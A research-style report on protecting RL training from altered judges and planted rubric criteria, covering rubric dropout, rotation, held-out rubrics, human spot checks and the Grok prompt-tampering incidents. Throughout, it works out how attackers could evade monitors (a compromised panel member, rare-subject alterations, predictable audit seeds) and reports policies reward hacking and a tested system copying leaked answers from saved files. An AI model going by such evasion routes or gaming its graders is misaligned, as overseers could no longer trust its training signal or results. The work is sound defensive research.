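A reference panel should work best against a training judge that someone has altered to favour some feature in responses to common prompts. In five of Wang and colleagues' six runs with exploitation, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps of the start. A panel that graded every 25 steps would have about four chances to detect the increase. If the panel's scores diverged from the training judge's, the team could have the training judge regrade saved responses from before the divergence. Changed verdicts would point to a change in the judge. Unchanged verdicts would suggest that the policy had found an existing flaw, or that someone had altered the judge before training began.

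An alteration that affects only a rare subject is much harder to find. If the subject makes up 0.1% of prompts, a random set of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it entirely. Mahmoud and colleagues reused the same set at every checkpoint, so any subject missing from it would go untested for the whole run. Drawing 300 fresh prompts at each of 19 checkpoints would give the panel 5,700 prompts to grade. These would almost certainly include the subject, but only about six times. The average score would hardly move, so someone would have to look at the individual disagreements. The team would also still need the fixed set, because the exploitation rate compares the same prompts over time.

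An attacker could also target the panel. The exploitation rate counts a credit as wrong only if all three judges reject it, so one compromised panel member could hide the exploitation by accepting whatever the altered training judge accepts. Counting majority rejections as well would force the attacker to control two members.

Fresh prompts and a majority rule don't help if the fault is in the shared rubric. The team would need a standard that the rubric's author didn't write, which could come from judges who aren't given the rubric or from a separate rubric kept out of training.

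## Rotating and held-out rubrics

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every training step, so a flawed or planted criterion can shape the whole run. Rotating rubrics can reduce this influence, and a held-out rubric can help reveal it.

### Ignoring some criteria at each step

Yang and colleagues tested a simple form of rotation called Rubric Dropout. At each step, the training program leaves a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria out of the reward but always keeps at least three. The judge still marks every criterion, so dropout needs no extra judging and the team can log the full score.

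The program has to use the same subset for every response to a prompt, because GRPO compares those responses with one another. In the ankle-sprain example from the first section, Response 1 met every criterion that Response 3 met and also said when to see a doctor. Suppose the program scored Response 1 on rest and cold packs, the warning about sport, and plain language, but scored Response 3 on rest and cold packs, recovery time, and plain language. Response 1 would get 3/5, or 0.6, Response 3 would get 4/4, or 1, and training would favour the worse response. With a shared subset, Response 1 could tie with Response 3 but never score lower.

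Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when some are near-duplicates. One medical rubric has one criterion for an explanation linking the risk of an elbow injury to ligament laxity, and another for the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If the program drops each criterion independently half the time, at least one remains three quarters of the time and keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording into blocks, and dropping or keeping each block as a unit.

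### Gains and remaining decline

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows the average score that a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave each model between steps 400 and 600. HealthBench-Hard is the harder part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA contains questions about research literature.

| Model size (parameters) | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
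|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 7.0 points on ResearchQA and 3.0 on HealthBench-Hard. The researchers also tried dropping 60% of the criteria with the largest model on medical prompts. That model scored 0.5 points lower than it did without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

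The 3-point gain is uncertain. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout. Of these dropout settings, the researchers ran only this one twice, and the second run scored 23.1, about the same as the model without dropout. The ResearchQA gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes, but each comes from a single run.

Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. The 2.8-point gap comes from a comparison with that weak second run. In the first pair of runs, block dropout scored lower, 25.1 against 26.2.

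Dropout also didn't prevent most of the late decline. On ResearchQA, the largest model's score peaked near step 200 in all three runs. By step 600 it had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4 late in training. A team with a good reference judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak, and dropout is more useful to a team that can't tell when the peak has passed.

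### A planted criterion under dropout

Yang and colleagues studied flaws that nobody had planted. To see what dropout would do to a planted one, suppose that a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and someone has replaced one of them with "Recommends a certain brand of bandage". Without dropout, that criterion carries a tenth of the weight at every step. If the program drops half the criteria, the planted one counts in half the steps, but it is then one of five and carries a fifth of the weight:

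expected weight = 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

A criterion's expected weight stays the same at any dropout rate, because its weight when included rises in exact proportion to how rarely it appears.

The effect on training shrinks somewhat because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the nine honest criteria can't separate the responses, the planted one determines the whole advantage when it is present and contributes nothing when it is absent, so the average push towards the brand name is half as strong. If responses meet each criterion independently and equally often, the push is about 71% as strong. The honest criteria's influence weakens by the same proportion, so the planted one keeps its share.

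The analysis by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Before the division, dropout only multiplies the expected advantage by a constant and adds noise. The noise is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on one criterion. This may be why dropout slows the learning of shortcuts, but the researchers present that explanation only as an intuition.

Slower learning may not be enough, because the planted criterion would still count in about 300 steps of a 600-step run. In the earlier experiments with a deliberate bonus, one policy began exploiting the bonus at step 68. That bonus was larger than a tenth of the score, so the comparison is loose, but 300 steps is more than four times as long.

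Several planted criteria with the same aim would be even harder to drop. If three of the ten served that aim and the program dropped five at random, all three would disappear in only 8% of steps. Block dropout would help if their wording was similar, and if it wasn't, the team could group criteria that responses tend to pass or fail together. In a small test on saved verdicts, this cut the average correlation between a dropped criterion and its closest surviving match from 0.41 to 0.07. This is a best case, since the researchers built and tested the groups on the same verdicts.

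Dropout doesn't protect against a compromised judge that marks favoured responses as meeting every criterion, because those responses score 1 whichever criteria the program keeps. Dropout also doesn't repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this point about training-time methods in general and proposes fixing rubric defects before training starts.

### Rotating among independent rubrics

A team could instead have four authors each write a complete rubric for the same prompts, then pick one rubric at random for each prompt at each step. If one author plants a criterion, it counts in a quarter of the steps and still has a tenth of the weight when it does, so its expected weight falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. Dropout can't reduce the expected weight this way because it always draws from the same compromised rubric.

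The table compares the options for rubrics with ten equal criteria. Push is the average difference in advantage between responses that meet the planted criterion and those that don't, relative to a single fixed rubric. The last column assumes that responses meet each criterion independently and equally often, and that each prompt has many responses.

| Arrangement | Steps where the planted criterion counts | Expected weight | Push if honest criteria tie | Push if they vary |
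|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rubric | All | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| One rubric, half dropped | Half | 10% | 50% | 71% |
| Four rubrics, one per step | A quarter | 2.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Four rubrics, averaged at every step | All | 2.5% | 100% | 50% |

Averaging gives the planted criterion the same expected weight as rotation but more influence, because the division magnifies small differences, as it does when judges are averaged. With rotation, responses that tie on the honest criteria get no advantage in three quarters of the steps. Rotation also requires judging against only one rubric per step.

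Rotation still doesn't remove the planted aim. The compromised rubric would be used in about 150 steps of a 600-step run, and the other three might not penalise mentioning a brand name. If one of them penalised irrelevant recommendations, it would counteract the planted aim. Four authors are more likely than one to include such a criterion, but the team can't count on it.

The arithmetic also holds only if the rubrics are independent. If their writers edited a common draft, or used the same model to write the criteria, all four rubrics could contain the same planted aim, and rotation would not help. An altered rubric that passes the usual benchmark could also enter the rotation unnoticed, though it would affect only a quarter of the steps. None of the experiments described here trained a policy on several independent rubrics with a planted criterion in one of them, so the benefit in practice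 is unknown.

### What a held-out rubric can reveal

Training rewards the policy for satisfying every rubric in the rotation, including any flawed criteria. A held-out rubric avoids this because it never affects the reward. A separate group writes it, and the team regularly grades the same saved responses with both it and the training rubric. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the policy is probably learning something that the separate group didn't want.

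*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far scores on training-like and held-out criteria can diverge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and graded its HealthBench answers against two sets of criteria, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge for both. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for each prompt, which are similar in kind to the training rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on consensus criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

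Most of the damage happened early. In three repeats of the training, the average score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A team that used its held-out rubric only at the end would have discovered the drop about 250 steps too late.

The held-out score fell even though nobody had tampered with these rubrics, so a fall isn't evidence of an attack. The researchers attribute much of the drop to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision by collecting easier points. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9. But grouping could make a planted criterion more powerful, because a good response without the planted feature would lose credit for the whole group.

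A held-out rubric is safer when the judges applying it are also kept out of training. Yang and colleagues used held-out test rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics, but only Claude's scores on them revealed the decline. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge did show a loss, but a smaller one.

Even then, a held-out rubric can miss a brand name in otherwise good answers, as can judges who aren't given the rubric. In the ten-criterion example, the training score could rise by up to 0.1, but the training and held-out scores often differ by more than that without an attacker. It would be more informative to compare individual criteria, by listing the training criteria whose pass rates rose most and checking whether the held-out rubric includes anything similar. A criterion that rewards a brand name should stand out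 on that list.

### Keeping a held-out rubric independent

A held-out rubric is independent if whoever could have corrupted the training rubric had no influence over it. It therefore needs different authors, who work from different sources and don't see the training criteria. If they use a model to help them write, it should be a different model from the one used to write the training rubric. Nobody should be able to edit both rubrics.

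The test prompts also need to be checked for overlap with the training data, even when the two datasets have different names. Yang and colleagues trained on a science collection that its creators had built from ResearchQA, which Yang's team also used for testing. Only 368 of the 703 test prompts were absent from the training data, so the team reported results on those alone.

A held-out rubric can also lose its independence when developers use it to select models, even if it never sets a reward. Suppose they save 20 equally good versions of a model and score each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The version with the highest score will, on average, appear about 1.9 points better than it is. Repeated selection will also favour models that exploit real flaws in the rubric, as training on it would, but more slowly.

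The held-out rubric's contents can leak into training in other ways. Developers who see a failure on the held-out rubric may add a criterion to the training rubric to fix it. That may improve the model, but the held-out rubric is no longer an independent test of that failure. Public rubrics are especially vulnerable to leakage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses HealthBench only for testing, whereas *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains on 4,000 HealthBench examples and tests on the 1,000 harder ones, HealthBench-Hard. This tests the *EvoRubrics* model on new prompts, but not against an independent standard.

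A team can slow this wear by keeping two held-out rubrics. It could use one for routine monitoring and the other only for major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The team should replace the second rubric once it has influenced a decision.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

Rotation and held-out rubrics rely on criteria that people or models wrote in advance. Some newer systems add criteria during training in response to the policy's behavior, which can close loopholes that nobody foresaw.

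*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with human-written rubrics. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier or original version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that step.

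With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. Adjusted for response length, the win rate rose less, from 28.0% to 30.4%. In a separate run on expert science problems, accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes cited reports. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's responses and the search results behind them, then writes criteria that reward newly found facts or penalise bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to score well on citations. The system discards any criterion on which all responses score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. Training raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6,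 but evolving rubrics account for only a small part of this gain. Compared with fixed rubrics based on an initial web search, they added at most 2 points.

Results from other groups are mixed. *EvoRubrics* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with online elicitation earned 8.0% of the available points on HealthBench-Hard, down from 23.8% before reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model earned 37.7%, about the same as with fixed rubrics. Each figure comes from one run.

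*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often trained policies showed known patterns of reward hacking. Its table includes *DR Tulu* and another method that writes new criteria during training.

| Method | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Two methods with fixed rubrics | 13.8% and 14.7% | 7.4% and 8.5% |
| Two methods that write new criteria | 11.0% and 10.1% | 9.6% and 8.8% |
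| *EvoRS* | 6.5% | 5.3% |

New criteria reduced reward hacking in writing but not in roleplay. *EvoRS* did best in both, perhaps because it can also change how the system scores and combines criteria. Every five steps, an AI agent proposes changes to the grading system, and the program tests them on recent responses before adopting any.

### The model that writes the rubrics

These systems give the rubric-writing model a lot of influence. In the general-purpose dataset used by Rezaei and colleagues, a human-written rubric has about ten criteria. If the model adds eight more with similar weights, it controls over 40% of the score. Over three passes through 1,500 prompts, it would write roughly 36,000 criteria, far more than anyone is likely to read. An altered model could word the same aim differently for every prompt, so a reviewer would find no repeated phrase. A vendor that serves the model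 remotely, or an employee who can edit its instructions, would have enough access to alter it in this way.

The rubric writer in *DR Tulu* reads text from web pages, so an outsider could try to influence the criteria by publishing a page, without any access to the developer's systems. None of these studies tested such an attack. One version of the system reduces this exposure by giving the rubric writer only the final answers. That version also used the much smaller Qwen3-8B both to write rubrics and to judge. It still gained 4.4 points over the model before reinforcement learning, compared with 5.7 for the main version at the same stage.

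The rule for keeping criteria could also help an attacker. A planted criterion that only some responses meet has a wide spread, so the system keeps it. Once every response meets it, the spread is zero and the system deletes it. By the end of training, the policy could have learned the planted behaviour with no trace of it in the final rubric, so a team would need every version of the rubric to investigate. Favouring criteria with a wide spread may hurt performance even without an attacker. In the medical experiments by Yang and colleagues, a method that gave such criteria more weight scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training.

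*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a rubric writer that learn together may settle on a new and less visible form of reward hacking. In *EvoRubrics*, both are versions of the same base model, and the researchers caution that training could amplify their shared biases. Their results show that an outside standard helps. When they rewarded the rubric writer partly for staying close to existing rubrics, the 4-billion-parameter policy earned 60.5% of the available points on a second medical test, compared with 41.7% without those rubrics and 56.0% for the original model.

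A permanent set of human-written criteria limits the rubric writer's share of the score. Rezaei and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both keep their initial criteria throughout training, though Shao and colleagues use a model to write most of theirs. Permanent criteria have the same weakness as averaging several rubrics, because the new criteria decide the whole advantage when responses tie on the permanent ones. A team that rewrites rubrics during training therefore still needs a held-out rubric that the rubric writer never sees. *EvoRS* used a version of this safeguard. It fixed its list of reward-hacking patterns before comparing methods and hid the list from the agent that redesigned the rewards.

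## Human spot checks of model judges

Unlike reference panels and held-out rubrics, spot checks use human graders. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that a few sets of human labels can correct a judge's average error better than a panel of 14 models can.

### Correcting a judge's average

Researchers, most at the National University of Singapore, gave 14 language models 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Each model wrote feedback on the programs, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The researchers had human labels for the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of those six took about 200 person-hours.

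The judges were much too lenient. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

A team that knows both rates can work backwards from the judge's verdicts:

share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

g is the share of feedback that is valid, a is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and r is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. If g is 90%, a is 96% and r is 25%, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 93.9% of all feedback. Solving for g from that acceptance rate gives (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 90%.

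Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to every model-judge pair at once and penalised solutions that deviated from the human labels. The table shows the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 4.8 |
| Best panel rule: reject if any four judges do | 2.8 |
| Correction without human labels | 15.8 |
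| Correction with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

One labelled set was enough to match the best panel. The advantage with five sets is probably smaller than it looks, because the 1.2 is an average over tests that each left out one model, while the 2.8 is the panel's worst result across all six.

The correction assumes that a and r don't change, but an attacker would change them. If someone alters the judge in the example to accept all invalid feedback, it accepts 96.4% of the total. The old correction then gives (0.964 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 102%, which makes the model look perfect.

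Fresh human labels solve this problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler correction, which subtracts the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample from its average score. If the altered judge accepts 6.4 percentage points more of the sample than people do, the estimate returns to 90%. This works however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is drawn at random from the responses the judge is now grading.

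Neither correction fixes a training reward, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the advantages. The team can use the corrected average only to measure how good the policy really is.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge adds information to a human sample, but often not much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the judge's verdicts can make a random sample of human labels worth at most this many times its size:

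1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2. A thousand human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are then worth at most two thousand human labels. In the researchers' tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B.

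High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human labels. A judge that accepted all the feedback in the Singapore study would be right 92.5% of the time, but its verdicts wouldn't help identify the invalid feedback. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would save only about 6% of the human labels.

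The limit of 2 often won't apply in training, because the policy may be much weaker than the judge and checking an answer can be easier than writing one. But the formula applies to estimating an average score from a judge whose errors the team can measure, so a team that suspects tampering has less reason to count on any saving.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another approach uses human labels to decide which verdicts to trust. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed the judge several sets of example preferences from human annotators and measured its confidence by how consistently it picked the same response. They then used 500 human-labelled pairs to set a confidence threshold, starting near complete confidence and lowering it as long as a statistical upper bound on the judge's error rate stayed below their target. When a cheap judge wasn't confident enough,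 a stronger one took over, and if none was confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

With a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries, the system judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every pair. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts only when its confidence was at least 90% met the target in just 42% of trials, because model judges tend to overestimate how often people agree with them.

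A team could have people grade the remaining 44.3% of cases, which is feasible for a final evaluation but not for training rewards. In a run with 76,800 responses, like those of Lyu and colleagues, people would have to grade about 34,000.

The guarantee also covers only the judge and the kind of data used to set the threshold. The policy's responses change during training and may stop resembling that data. A compromised judge could also give its altered verdicts the highest confidence score, so no person would review them. A team should therefore check some confident verdicts too.

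### How many checks it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share p of the cases, and a person checks n cases at random. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a judge's fault affects a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random spot checks include at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a fault in 1 case in 100, that is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 299 checks after rounding up.

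| Share of cases with the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The numbers in the table apply only if the person always recognises the fault. If they notice it only 70% of the time, they need 427 checks instead of 299. Uncompromised judges also make mistakes, so one wrong verdict in 299 is not a sign of tampering. The numbers are useful mainly for faults that look suspicious on sight, such as a brand name in medical advice.

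Reading responses can reveal a judge's errors without any statistics. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, using a judge that compared each idea with the abstract of a published paper. The researchers read the model's outputs and found that it sometimes wrote a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that its own idea matched the abstract, and gave the model full reward.

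Other faults only make a judge less accurate, and no single verdict looks suspicious. The team then has to compare the judge's error rate with its usual one. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of labels is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the judge's normal accuracy and p₁ its accuracy after the fall. The figure 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. The altered rubrics of Ding and colleagues lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 54.7% in one domain and from 61.9% to 52.4% in another:

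- For the larger fall, n = [(1.645 × 0.379 + 0.842 × 0.498) / 0.279]², or about 14 labels.
- For the smaller fall, n = [(1.645 × 0.486 + 0.842 × 0.499) / 0.095]², or about 165 labels.

The formula is rough for very small samples. An exact calculation gives 16 labels for detecting the larger fall, with an alarm if the judge gets six or more wrong. Both results assume that the team already knows the judge's normal accuracy. If the team has to measure that accuracy too, detecting the smaller fall takes about 335 labels under each rubric.

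These numbers are small, but every label has to come from the affected domain. If the domain makes up 2% of prompts, a random sample needs about 700 labels to include 14 from it, and about 8,250 to include 165. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would need about 29,000 labels to detect a fall of 27.9 points in that domain if the judge was equally accurate elsewhere, because the fall would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.6 points.

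### Choosing which responses to check

The way a team picks its sample determines which faults it can find.

| Sample | Most useful against | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Faults that affect many responses | Faults confined to a rare subject |
| Stratified (a set number from each category) | A fall in accuracy within one category | Rare faults that don't follow the team's categories, such as a trigger phrase |
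| Disagreement-led (cases where judges differ) | One altered judge on a panel | Errors that all the judges share, including those from an altered rubric |

Jain and colleagues suggest disagreement-led sampling as a way to reduce labelling. Its main weakness is that it misses errors that all the judges share. In Jain's data, all 14 judges accepted the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so a person who saw only disputed cases would never have seen it. That person would also have missed the 29 unanimous errors in Kohli's study.

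Stratified sampling fixes this if it includes the cases on which the judges agree. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) sorts administrative texts into six groups by how three AI readers voted on whether each text concerned research. People then label a sample from every group, including the two unanimous ones. Because each text's chance of selection is known, the researchers can weight the results correctly, counting a text with a 1-in-50 chance as 50 texts.

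Within each group, texts about larger sums of money are more likely to be selected, and people check the largest research grants and commitments in full. A training team could use the size of a response's advantage in the same way, since an error matters more if it causes a larger update. The team would need to give every response some chance of selection, however small its advantage.

Random selection within each group makes the estimate trustworthy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a model's reported confidence is used only to form the groups, so poor confidence scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations where all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The method's error guarantee still held because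 it relied on random human audits and not on the judges' accuracy.

Using fewer human labels can make an attacker harder to catch. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in categories where the judge predicts human ratings well. That is sensible if the judge has not been compromised, but an attacker who knew the plan would alter verdicts in the categories that people check least. A team can limit this risk by setting a minimum number of checks for every category, based on the smallest fall in accuracy it wants to detect.

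### Items with known answers

A team can also mix in items whose correct verdict it already knows. One such item exposed cheating in the contract-review tests described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. Its expected answer mistakenly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest analysis could produce that answer, so a perfect score should have been impossible.

Some runs passed all 47 cases, including impossible ones, because the system under test had found saved files with the expected answers and copied them. Without access to files, it passed 68.1% of the cases. The developer now deliberately includes impossible cases and investigates any perfect score.

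An impossible case detects leaked answers but doesn't reveal whether a judge has been altered. To test a judge, a team could add a criterion that no response can meet and exclude it from the reward. A judge that credited a response with meeting the criterion would be faulty or compromised. Nobody has tested this method against an attacker, and it would miss a judge that favours only responses containing a secret trigger.

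The fixed set of human-labelled responses suggested earlier for a panel also works for a single judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls these responses anchors and has the judge regrade them throughout the run.

The hard part is deciding when a shift in a model judge's scores is large enough to matter. Each test for a shift adds another chance of a false alarm. Li found that an ordinary 5% test, repeated after every new score, raised one in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

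In Li's alternative, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has moved in a certain direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units, which triggers an alarm, is at most 1%. With five criteria and two directions there are ten gamblers, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

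Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of responses. The new judge was only slightly more lenient.

| Anchors | How often the judge regraded one | Change detected, assistant responses | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

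With 200 anchors, detection typically took about 500 items, and 2 of 60 unchanged streams raised a false alarm. The same setup also detected a stricter scoring prompt in 97% of runs on assistant responses, which suggests it could catch some altered rubrics.

The method pools all subjects, so it is much worse at detecting a change confined to one. A team could use separate anchors for each subject, but would then need more anchors. Like other comparisons with a judge's past behaviour, the method would miss a judge that someone altered before the start. The team can still find that problem from the human labels by checking the size of the initial gap.

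### Errors and dishonesty among raters

Human labels also contain errors. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two raters graded 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed on eight. According to the final labels, the judge had wrongly rejected ten answers, all expressed differently from the reference, and correctly accepted 16. Those 16 are weak evidence that the judge rarely accepts wrong answers. If the sample were random, it would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors even if 17% of the answers the judge accepts were wrong.

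Random mistakes by raters make a fall in the judge's accuracy look smaller than it is. If there are two possible verdicts and a rater gives the wrong one 10% of the time, independently of the judge, a 9.5-point fall looks like a 7.6-point fall. Detecting it then takes about 260 labels instead of 165. Using several raters per item can reduce this noise.

Salimi and colleagues used a majority vote of seven experts to label 177 research ideas. They then revised their judge until the experts had accepted 100% of the ideas it accepted, up from 85% for the first version. They compared many versions of the judge on the same 177 ideas, so some of the improvement may come from fitting that set. Even on new ideas, 177 correct acceptances in a row would leave room for a false acceptance rate of about 1.7%. The judge accepted fewer than 177 ideas, since the set also contained bad ones, so the rate could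 be higher than that.

Raters may also ask a model for help. The 60-answer audit flagged one item for this reason, and removing it barely changed the result. If many raters do this, the human check becomes another model judge, possibly from the same family as the one being checked. High agreement between raters doesn't rule this out, because raters who consult the same model will agree with each other. A team could detect model use by including items that popular models are known to get wrong, or prevent it by having raters work on computers without access to a model.

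A dishonest rater is harder to deal with. If one rater in ten approves every altered verdict and the team assigns items at random, the number of checks needed to detect a fault in 1 case in 100 rises only from 299 to 332. But if that rater is the only specialist in the affected subject, more checks won't help. Stratified sampling increases this risk because it can send a whole subject to one or two people. It would help to give some items to a second rater, chosen at random from outside the first rater's team, without telling either rater which items are duplicates.

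The software that stores the labels can also introduce errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that recorded contract clauses as compliant whenever certain text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An automated system then removed correct tax rules from its own instructions to match the false labels. Someone could cause the same damage deliberately by editing the stored labels. Keeping the reviewers' comments makes it possible to spot labels that contradict them.

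### Why grades must be fixed before the sample is drawn

These sample sizes are enough only if an attacker can't tell which responses people will check. An attacker who knows the sample in advance can have an honest judge grade those responses and alter only the grades of the rest. The chance of detection is then zero, whether people check 300 responses or 30,000.

Research audits often make their random draws predictable so that others can repeat them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a script with a fixed seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices, and the 60-answer audit used 2026 as its seed. This is good practice when everyone is honest, but an attacker who knows the script and the seed can find out which answers will be checked before the raters see them.

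It is safer for the judge to grade a whole batch before anyone draws the sample. The team then stores the grades where the people who run the judge can't change them. After that, someone else draws the sample using a random number that nobody could have known earlier. The team can publish the number afterwards so that others can repeat the draw. The raters grade the sampled responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence their grades.

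The last step is to compare the stored grades with both the raters' grades and the rewards used in training. Without the comparison to rewards, an attacker could store unaltered grades for the raters to check and send altered ones to training. A program can make that comparison for every response because it needs no human judgment.

Human raters usually take longer to grade a sample than the training program takes to use the rewards, so a spot check will often find a fault only after the policy has learned from it. To undo the damage, the team needs a copy of the policy saved before the first affected batch, and it should keep that copy at least until the raters have finished.

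## Records of who changed a rubric

A provenance record should show what changed and which training steps used the change, because the team needs both when a spot check finds that a policy has learned something wrong. An incident at xAI, which involved a system prompt rather than a rubric, shows how hard this information is to reconstruct without a record.

### An unauthorised change to Grok

A system prompt is the instructions a developer puts before every conversation with a chatbot. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa.

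The company said the change had bypassed its prompt review process, but it didn't say who was responsible or how they did it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes a similar case from that February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, apparently thinking it would help.

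After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. But xAI's public copy wasn't always complete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments, and xAI's explanation quoted a line from the prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line never appeared in the published history. Employees were updating the public copy by hand, and he urged xAI to automate the updates.

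xAI's GitHub page shows that the company last updated the public copy of Grok's prompts on 18 November 2025. It still hadn't changed them by 10 September 2026, almost ten months later, when it updated several other projects. An outsider can't tell whether Grok's instructions stayed the same all that time or the public copy is out of date.

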